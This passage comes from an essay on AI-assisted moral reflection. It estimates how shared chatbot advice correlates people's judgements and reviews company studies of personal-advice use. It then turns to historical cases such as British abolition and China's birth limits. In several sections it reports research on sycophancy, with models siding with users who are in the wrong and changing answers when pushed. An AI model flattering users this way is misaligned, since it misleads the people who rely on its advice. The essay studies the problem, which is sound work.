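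Krügel and colleagues' results give some idea of how large ρ might be. Suppose that one chatbot gives everybody the same advice on the bridge dilemma, and that this advice is as likely to be right as wrong. If 70% say yes after one kind of advice and 27% after the other, the shared advice alone produces a correlation ρ of about 0.19 between any two people's answers. Even a very large crowd would then be worth only about five independent people. The correlation is probably lower for everyday decisions, since people have usually thought about their own lives before they ask. The chatbot of 2022 also gave different answers depending on how people worded the question, which would make people's errors more independent but the advice arbitrary.

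Having several advisors would help, but less so if the models share errors. If the million people were split evenly among five models whose errors were unrelated, and the correlation among users of the same model was 0.1, they would be worth 50 independent people instead of ten. If the models shared some errors, so that users of different models still had a correlation of 0.05, the crowd would be worth only about 17, and adding more models could never raise that above 20.

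Different models do seem to share at least one error. Cheng and colleagues found flattery across models from seven developers, and they attribute it partly to a shared practice of training models to satisfy users immediately. They reported how often the models sided with people who were in the wrong, but not whether the models did so on the same posts. If two models each side with the post's author in 51% of these cases and their errors are unrelated, both will do so in about 26%, and a person who asks both will often hear another view. If the models err on exactly the same posts, both will side with the author in 51%, and the second opinion is useless.

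The formula covers only the accuracy of people's average opinion, and people can learn from one another in other ways. At a correlation of 0.1, nine tenths of the variation in people's answers still comes from their own circumstances and characters. Someone looking for an unusual way to share the care of a parent would find plenty of variety among a million such people, even though their average opinion was no better than that of ten independent people. Mill's experiments of living would suffer at higher correlations, when few people still tried anything the common advisor did not suggest. The formula also assumes that one answer is right for everybody. Where the right answer depends on the person, the daughter is no worse off if a neighbour with a different father makes the same mistake, but she is worse off if both have taken a general principle from the same model and neither meets anyone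 who questions it.

### Reflection over years

The experiments last minutes, whereas AI-assisted reflection is supposed to go on for years. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up for as long as ten months, longer than any earlier study of persuasion by conversational AI that they know of. Their result could mean that people's views are stable. But someone with a personal advisor would talk to it repeatedly, and nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations. Ten such conversations would move a person by 19 points if their lasting effects added up, but by about two if each only renewed the effect of the one before.

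People who consult an advisor for years could also learn which kinds of advice to distrust, as Landes and colleagues' participants failed to do after three exchanges. Or they could lose the habit of working things out, a worry that Landes and colleagues raise. A half-hour experiment can't show which would happen, because nobody gains or loses much of a skill in that time.

The participants mostly had nothing at stake. They judged strangers, rated policies, or gave away part of a £1 bonus, and did not have to live with their decisions afterward. A decision like the daughter's has months of consequences, during which she can see how her father is doing and change her mind. The argument relies on this feedback to correct bad advice, and the experiments leave it out. They also leave out friends, who would hear about the decision and might tell her that the advice was nonsense.

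A longer trial would be possible but difficult. Researchers could give several thousand people an advisor that makes recommendations, one that asks questions, or none, and ask them every year which of their decisions they still endorse and why. Some participants would drop out, and those who felt let down by their advisor might be the most likely to leave. People assigned no advisor would get one elsewhere. The models would also change faster than the trial, much as ChatGPT had changed its answer to the trolley problem by the time Krügel and colleagues published their results. Endorsement is also an imperfect measure, since an advisor that flattered its users would probably do well on it.

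## How people use AI for personal advice, and what they say they want from it

The experiments mostly asked people about someone else's dilemma, while the companies that run AI assistants hold records of people asking about their own jobs, partners and parents. These records have no comparison group, so they show what people ask and what answers they get, but not what people would have decided alone. Most of the large studies come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a conflict of interest because they are studying their own products. They also use their own models to classify the conversations and publish only summary figures.

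### How much AI use is personal advice

Estimates of how often people ask for personal advice run from under 1% to about 6%, mostly because researchers counted different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard colleague, used automated classifiers to sort a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total by July 2025. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, which a United Nations University article cites as evidence that AI is not becoming people's therapist.

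But OpenAI spreads personal advice across several topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts health and self-care under practical guidance, and personal letters under writing. If the daughter asked how to cope with her father's bad nights, or wanted help with a message to her brother, neither request would probably count towards the 1.9%.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has tried two definitions. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) looked for "affective" conversations, defined as personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, such as coaching, counselling or companionship. These made up 2.9% of chats, in a study with a main sample of about 4.5 million.

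Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a definition closer to what a personal AI advisor would do. It started with a million chats from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A classifier then selected the roughly 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, leaving out requests for information or general opinions. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. The five smaller categories, two of which were ethics and spirituality, together made up less than a quarter. Many value questions don't show up in these figures because each chat was counted only under its main topic. For example, the daughter's question about leaving surgery might well have been counted under careers.

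*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) looked directly for conflicts between values in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to a chatbot. A classifier identified 92 requests for advice among 10,000 opening requests in English. In 23 of those 92, or a quarter, it found a conflict between values from a standard list of 19.

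| Records | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, opening requests | Requests for advice | 0.9% of requests |
| ChatGPT, up to July 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| Claude, 2025 | Personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive | 2.9% of chats |
| Claude, March and April 2026 | Questions about what to do in one's own life | 6% of chats |

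If a quarter of Claude's guidance chats involved a conflict of values, the chats with a conflict would make up about 1.5% of all its chats. This is a rough guess, because the quarter comes from only 92 WildChat requests. The true share could be anywhere from 17% to 35%, and WildChat's users are more technical than most. The classifier also used only the first message of each chat, so it missed any conflict that came up later.

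People do ask AI assistants the kinds of questions that proponents of AI-assisted reflection have in mind. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), which drew test questions from an earlier version of WildChat, describes users asking about obligations, guilt, forgiveness and family conflict. But most people use assistants mainly for other things, and the records contain little about anyone who works through such a question over months.

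### How often Claude disagrees

In the 2025 study, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling chats, mainly to protect the user's wellbeing. A low rate isn't a fault in itself, since someone who wants help preparing for an interview may have said nothing to object to. The 2026 study used a more useful measure, a classifier that judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. Anthropic found flattery in 9% of guidance chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, two of the subjects in which value questions come up most.

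Users argued with Claude in 21% of relationship chats, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude flattered users in 18% of the chats in which they argued and in 9% of the rest. A user who argues with her advisor is still judging for herself, as the knowledge argument's fourth premise requires. But the advisor is more likely to flatter her, and she may take this as a sign that she was right.

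These rates are much lower than the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues chose only quarrels in which a forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, while Anthropic looked at every request for guidance, including many in which the user had a good plan. Anthropic's classifier, itself a Claude model, also had no outside verdict on who was right and had to recognise flattery from one person's account of events.

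Anthropic then created artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways users had pushed back, and trained newer models on them. To test these models, it gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and an older model changed its answer when the person pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changes between models.

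### People who hand over the judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often users let the AI decide, which is closer to the fourth premise. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They examined 1.5 million Claude chats from one week in December 2025, using a tool that reports patterns without showing anyone the conversations. A small model first discarded chats of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on three scales, one each for the risk that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

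On the scale for value judgements, a chat scores "none" if the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. It scores "mild" if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion, and "moderate" if the AI becomes the judge of right and wrong, as when someone asks to be told whether they are a good person. A "severe" case is a user who systematically hands over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic's summary of the paper gives these approximate rates:

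| Risk of distorting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |

The ratings are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can separate asking for an opinion from handing over the judgement.

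Rates across all chats also understate the rates among chats about people's lives, because about 40% of all chats concerned software. Among chats about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% were moderate or severe on at least one scale. On the value scale alone, 7,883 chats were moderate or severe, or about one in 190 of all chats. If all of these were requests for personal guidance, and guidance made up 6% of chats in December, as it did the following spring, then users handed over a value judgement to at least a moderate degree in about 9% of guidance chats. The share would be higher among chats that raised a conflict of values.

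In the typical case, a user asks "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?" about a partner or relative, and Claude gives a verdict, such as calling the partner toxic or telling the user to leave. Nearly all of these users asked for the judgement, and few disputed it. On the action scale, the most common pattern was Claude writing a complete script, such as a message to a former partner, that the user appeared to send unchanged. Some users asked the AI to "think instead of me".

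Sharma and colleagues base these scales on the view that values are personal and that people must discover them for themselves, so a confident verdict counts as a risk even if it is correct. But if a woman describes being beaten and Claude calls her husband abusive, few people would say that Claude had distorted her values. They accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that patients reasonably defer to doctors. The rates therefore show how often people asked for verdicts and got them, not how often they ended up with values that were not their own.

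Evidence of actual harm is rarer. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of chats, and signs that a user had taken on a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Some people sent Claude's messages to relatives or romantic interests and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such case involving value judgements in this sample. But their method could detect one only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, and regret about a duty may come years later.

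Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 chats from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started giving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people may also submit fewer complaints about them, which would make personal chats a larger share of the rated chats. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

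Krügel and colleagues' participants moved by dozens of percentage points towards whatever advice they read, while only a small fraction of Claude's users visibly gave up their judgement. These results measure different things. Someone who reads a recommendation, finds it reasonable and quietly adopts it would have counted as influenced in the experiment, but would probably score "none" or "mild" in the records. The low rates in the records are therefore weak evidence that people weigh advice for themselves. Claude's users also usually asked for a verdict, whereas participants in the experiments received advice whether or not they wanted it. So when the fourth premise fails, it may more often be because the user asks the advisor to take over than because the advisor does so unasked.

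### What users reward and what they say

The thumbs ratings are also evidence of what people want. Chats with a moderate or severe risk on any of the three scales got a higher share of thumbs up than the average chat. But when users showed signs of having acted on the advice or adopted a judgement that was not theirs, they rated the chats well below average. Users who had come to believe something false still rated their chats favourably, presumably because they did not know it was false.

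This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer a flattering AI and are more willing to use it again. But the ratings are limited because people choose which chats to rate and tend to pick the very good and the very bad. They also rate only the answer they got, so the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a more challenging one.

Companies train models partly on human preferences, so these ratings could affect how AI advisors behave. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to draw a model into making the user's decision. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 answers and used a preference model, a program that scores answers by predicting human preferences, to select the best. The standard preference model selected answers that made the decision for the user about as often as random selection would have. The training signal therefore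 neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers, although the raw thumbs ratings might suggest that it would encourage them.

People who use AI for advice don't necessarily prefer it to human advice. Some told Claude that they used it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Their alternative was often no advice at all, so their use of an AI shows little about whether they would choose it over a good human advisor. People's trust in AI advice also doesn't always match their use of it, as in the 12-country study of moral advice. Similarly, someone who says in a survey that they want an advisor to challenge them may still give a thumbs down when it does. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people just after they get advice and again a year later.

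People in different countries also use assistants for different things. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all, rather than relying on a company for data. Personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations in every country. Religious questions stood out in Nigeria and Pakistan, self-reflection in Brazil, and health in India and Brazil. The participants were mostly young people who did paid online tasks, and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries. Differences between the countries may also partly reflect differences between the samples, since the typical Brazilian participant was 32 and the typical Pakistani 24.

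In the donated histories, which go back to December 2022, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in each country. The trend also appeared within individual users. The share in which people delegated a task did not grow. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. Such conversations may be closer to AI-assisted reflection than requests for a verdict are, although they can also be small talk. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants mainly treated ChatGPT as an assistant or advisor but increasingly as a companion, and that they mostly spoke aloud when using it as a companion.

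### How many separate sources of advice there are

Under the fifth premise, people learn from one another's choices, but they learn less if those choices follow the same advice. About 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August 2026 that more than a billion people were using it. People also come to rely on it for more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they did at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

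A count of users is not a market share, because one person can consult several assistants. Many people also meet AI through a search engine or a messaging app instead of ChatGPT. But unequal shares matter for how much a crowd can know. In the last section's example, a million people split evenly among five unrelated models were worth 50 independent people. If four models instead had 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the users, with the same correlation of 0.1 within each model, the crowd would be worth only about

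1 / (0.1 × (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 24.

These shares are invented, but they show that adding small competitors helps little while most people stay with one supplier.

A single company's users mostly share one model. About 60% of the Claude chats that Sharma and colleagues examined used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic trained its newer models to flatter people less about their relationships, it changed the advice for everyone who would use them. Most users would probably welcome that change, and many separate advisors might never have made it. But the company could just as easily change how its models answer questions about duty or faith, and few users would know.

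A shared model may also suit some users better than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite earlier research that found leading models biased towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English. A Pakistani student who asks about an obligation to his parents may therefore get an answer that reflects another culture's customs.

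Why an advisor gives its advice may matter too. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of messages on consumer ChatGPT fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, which it said could help OpenAI's emerging advertising business. An advisor that earns money from advertisers has some of the shadow principals that Stocker and Lehr describe.

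In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of those who sought guidance mentioned having also turned to family, friends, professionals or other websites. The true figure is probably higher, since people don't have to tell Claude about their other sources. These sources could keep people's choices more varied than the number of AI suppliers suggests. Company records can't show whether they do, because the records rarely link one person's chats and end before the person decides.

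To test the fifth premise, researchers would have to find people who faced similar questions, compare the advice they got, and see whether their choices became more alike. Donated histories like those in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella would be a start, because they keep each person's conversations together and outside researchers can study them. Researchers would still have to ask the donors what they did next and whose advice they took.

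## Historical cases of dispersed and central moral choice

Experiments and company records follow people for a few years at most, while a change in a society's values can take generations. British abolition, China's birth limits and the growing acceptance of same-sex relationships in the United States cover longer periods, and they differed in how much individuals, campaigners and governments each decided. Nobody involved had a personal AI advisor, so we can only guess how one would have changed these cases.

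### The abolition of British slavery

In 1700 very few people thought slavery was wrong. The historian Robert Fogel, whom the Sentience Institute quotes, wrote that it "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". Quakers and some other religious and Enlightenment figures objected during the eighteenth century, and in 1787 campaigners in Britain founded a society to abolish the slave trade. They collected petitions and published eyewitness testimony, and some consumers gave up sugar and rum. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act that ended slavery in the colonies. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, credits these campaigners with essentially inventing the social movement.

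A planter in Jamaica fits Hayek's description of the man on the spot. He knew his land, his accounts and the people he forced to work far better than anyone in London did, yet he saw no reason to stop forcing them. In a February 2014 lecture at the University of Kansas, Elizabeth Anderson attributed such judgements to unaccountable power over others, which lets people enforce whatever they want and so leads them to confuse what they want with what is right. Her example is John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was a deeply religious man who traded, tortured and killed slaves without scruple. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

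The bias also affected slavery's opponents. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* retells Anderson's example of the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who held that slavery violated universal human rights but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. His principle was right, but he invented facts that let him delay applying it. Hayek might attribute this error to the distance between France and the colonies.

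After emancipation, observers misjudged freed people's choices even with the evidence in front of them, so distance does not explain the error. McDonald's *Between Slavery and Freedom* describes how, in August 1834, Parliament's act freed only children under six and bound everyone else to their former owners as apprentices for four to six years. Once they could choose, many freed people grew food for their families instead of sugar, recovered from their injuries and refused to work long hours. Many white abolitionists took this as a sign that they were not fit for freedom. Anderson points out that these abolitionists' ideal of freedom for themselves was to be their own boss.

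So the same results supported opposite conclusions, depending on who interpreted them. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, and concludes that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than white abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have brought them. This experiment in living corrected a moral mistake because the people living it could object when others misread the results.

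Tam agrees that the movement was decisive in Britain but disputes what it achieved. Enslaved people could not take part as equals, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority among the campaigners. Tam also argues that the British public did not need to learn that slavery was wrong. The trade's defenders mostly avoided moral arguments in favour of economic ones, and the public saw the trade as a necessary evil. The campaigners made it a matter of national honour, so people felt ashamed of it as Britons. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) supports this, arguing that a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting individuals to petition and give up slave-grown produce.

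The two accounts may fit different dates. Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings did little to bring about the 1807 ban on the slave trade, and that opponents of abolition invoked it more than supporters did. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* describes Jamaica by 1833 as a "powder-keg". Resistance by the enslaved therefore explains emancipation better than the end of the trade. Tam's distinction between knowing that something is wrong and acting on it is also less sharp than it seems, because people who call the slave trade a necessary evil have already weighed other people's suffering against their own prosperity, and Anderson would expect self-interest to affect how they weigh it.

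The case complicates the premise that whoever holds the relevant knowledge should decide, but does not refute it. The planter and the woman he enslaved were both on the spot, and she knew far more about what slavery was like, so under a strict reading of the premise she should have decided. But people who want to leave decisions to the man on the spot usually mean whoever already has the right to make them, and the law had given that right to the planter.

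Ending slavery required a common decision by Parliament, since few slaveholders would have given it up through their own reasoning. Some did change their minds in private. Anderson gives the example of William Henry Brisbane, an American slaveholder who was unsettled by a moral textbook in 1835. Public argument moved people in both directions. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes Protestants who defended slavery in increasingly idealistic terms while others attacked it. But Parliament acted only after many people had separately concluded that it should, including Quakers whom no central authority had told to object.

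An intent-aligned AI working for a planter would probably have helped him run his plantation. If it had flattered him, it would have said little about the people he enslaved. An advisor trained on everything in print by 1780 would have learned from very few books by enslaved people. Such an advisor might have done more good in Britain, where families deciding whether to buy sugar could have asked how it was made. Enslaved people, whose knowledge mattered most, would have had no advisor.

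### China's birth limits

In February 1980 Deng Xiaoping set a target of 1.2 billion people by the year 2000 to help quadruple China's income per head, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. That September the leadership announced the one-child policy in an open letter to members of the Communist Party and its youth league. The government was now deciding how many children couples should have, which is a value question for most of them.

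China's government had a reason for its one-child policy. Each child uses land, water and schools that other people need, which is an externality. But a child also grows up to support other people's parents, so a planner has to predict whether the net effect on others is good or bad. The government relaxed the policy several times from 1984, replaced it with a two-child limit in 2015 and allowed three children in 2021. Local governments began paying "baby bonuses", as *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* describes.

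*Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) lists the harms that critics have documented. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. Many more boys than girls were born, because couples who wanted a son and could have only one child had a strong reason to avoid having a girl. Parents who lost their only child often could not have another. Families also hid children from the authorities, which made the population figures that planners needed to judge the policy less reliable.

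Demographers disagree about how many births China's one-child policy prevented. Officials have long claimed 400 million. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, estimated that all of China's limits since 1971, including the milder ones before 1980, had reduced its 2015 population by 360 to 520 million. He used other countries to estimate how far births would have fallen without the limits. The lower figure is based on Vietnam, which had its own two-child programme, and the higher one on a group of 16 countries. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, reported calls for the journal to withdraw the paper. Zhongwei Zhao, a researcher with the Australian centre CEPAR, objected that Goodkind had not adequately separated the effect of the limits from that of China's social and economic transformation.

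Gietel-Basten and colleagues used synthetic control, combining data from other countries into an artificial China that matched the real one before the birth limits, then comparing the two afterwards. They found that the 1970s campaign urging people to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children did much to lower the birth rate, and that the one-child policy did much less. The raw figures fit this finding. *Social norms and fertility intentions* reports that the number of children a woman could expect to have fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.75 in 1979 and 1.15 in 2021, so about two thirds of the fall came before the one-child policy.

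Goodkind replied in a *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”* that the other side's choice of comparison was also subjective. He asked, too, how a policy could have caused so much harm if it hardly affected people's decisions about having children. But a limit that most couples would have stayed within anyway can still do terrible harm to the minority who wanted another child, and it can change which children are born without greatly changing how many. If Goodkind is right about the numbers, the policy achieved more of its aim but also overruled far more families.

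When China's birth limits ended, births did not recover much. Basten and Jiang (2015), in *Fertility in China*, had already doubted that the limits were holding back a large unmet wish for children. Couples may have come to want small families on their own, as people in many richer countries have. Or the policy may have led them to, since *Social norms and fertility intentions* attributes part of the change in attitudes to it. If so, the planners changed the preferences they should have consulted. Because they imposed limits almost everywhere, few unaffected families were left to show what couples would otherwise have chosen.

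This is evidence against a coercive planner with a fixed target, but weaker evidence against central decisions in general. The campaign of the 1970s was also central, and it was less restrictive. A government that had asked people what they wanted, and believed them, might have seen that births were already falling.

If millions of couples had already been discussing with personal AI advisors how many children they wanted, a summary of those conversations might have convinced the planners that persuasion was enough. But a government willing to force women to have abortions would also have wanted to know who was pregnant, and an advisor is one of the first to be told. A couple's safety would have depended on whether the state could read their advisor's records.

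### Same-sex relationships in the United States

Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports one of the fastest recorded changes in moral opinion and its partial reversal. Gallup first asked in 2001 whether gay and lesbian relations were morally acceptable.

| Year | Favour legal same-sex marriage | Find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
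| 1996 | 27% | – |
| 2001 | – | 40% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2024 | 69% | 64% |
| 2026 | 65% | 62% |

Anderson thinks the gay rights movement's decision to encourage people to come out was critical. When someone came out, relatives, neighbours and colleagues who already trusted that person could compare what they had heard about homosexuality with someone they knew well. This is close to Hayek's account of dispersed knowledge, though here the knowledge spread without prices.

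Her interview also covers Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice who in 1986 voted with the majority to uphold a state law against sodomy. He told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he did not know any gay people. The clerk could have corrected him, but coming out could be dangerous, partly because of laws like the one Powell upheld. A central decision-maker can thus miss things that people could easily put into words but are afraid to say.

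Experiments on personal contact have a mixed record. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a short talk with a gay canvasser changed voters' minds about same-sex marriage for months, but the journal *Science* retracted their paper after LaCour failed to produce his raw data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped to expose the problem, then found that conversations of about ten minutes reduced Miami voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. A good conversation may therefore have some of the effect that people attribute to meeting a member of the group.

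Courts and legislatures helped make the change possible. Massachusetts allowed same-sex couples to marry from 2004 after a ruling by its highest court, so people elsewhere could see what followed. The Supreme Court extended the right to every state in 2015. By then, according to Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S*, most Americans had favoured it for several years. The Court followed national opinion but overruled the majority in some states. Its ruling is more like a common rule than a common answer, since it lets couples marry without requiring anyone to approve.

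The decline in support for same-sex marriage since 2022 complicates the story of people learning from one another's lives. Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, though they still had gay relatives, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. Gallup notes that the fall coincided with a campaign by conservative leaders against diversity programmes. If many Republicans followed the same leaders, their judgements were correlated, and the fall need not reflect any new evidence. Some of the fall may also reflect changes in who identifies as Republican, because Gallup does not follow the same people from year to year.

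This case supports dispersed choice more strongly than the other two. A couple's relationship has little direct effect on anyone else, and the couple knows far more about it than a legislator does. But gay people needed legal protection before they could safely let others see their lives.

A personal AI advisor might have helped a frightened gay teenager in 1970 to understand himself. It might also have told him that he was ill, because American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a model trained on the best sources of the day would have repeated their view. Even a kind advisor could have slowed the wider change in attitudes, because if the teenager had confided in it instead of his brother, his brother would not have learned that he was gay.

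### What three chosen cases can support

Abolition shows that the person with the legal right to decide does not always judge best, and China's experience shows that a determined government can miss facts that families know. These cases can't show how often either failure happens. To estimate that, historians would need to study many value questions, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

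These three cases were selected by outcome. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* calls abolition philosophers' favourite example of moral progress, and its outcome is not in doubt. Selecting cases this way also makes it easy to judge past methods by whether they led to present beliefs. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how anyone can know that a change was moral learning without taking today's beliefs for granted. She looks at the process of change, especially whether it corrected the bias of the powerful. She accepts that movements can lead people away from the truth as well as towards it. Her test also works poorly for animals and infants, who cannot organise, although laws now protect both.

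None of these cases is purely dispersed or purely central. Parliament ended slavery after a popular campaign, Chinese couples evaded a central limit on births, and American courts and families influenced each other. The comparison is therefore mostly between mixtures, and different cases could favour another mixture.

Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for about a thousand years, and Tam notes that many parents knew it was cruel. It was also illegal, so central authority failed along with private judgement. Parents feared that a daughter with unbound feet would not find a husband, and no family could change that alone. The practice collapsed in the early twentieth century, after parents joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Parents needed to know that enough other families would stop too, rather than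 anything new about foot-binding.
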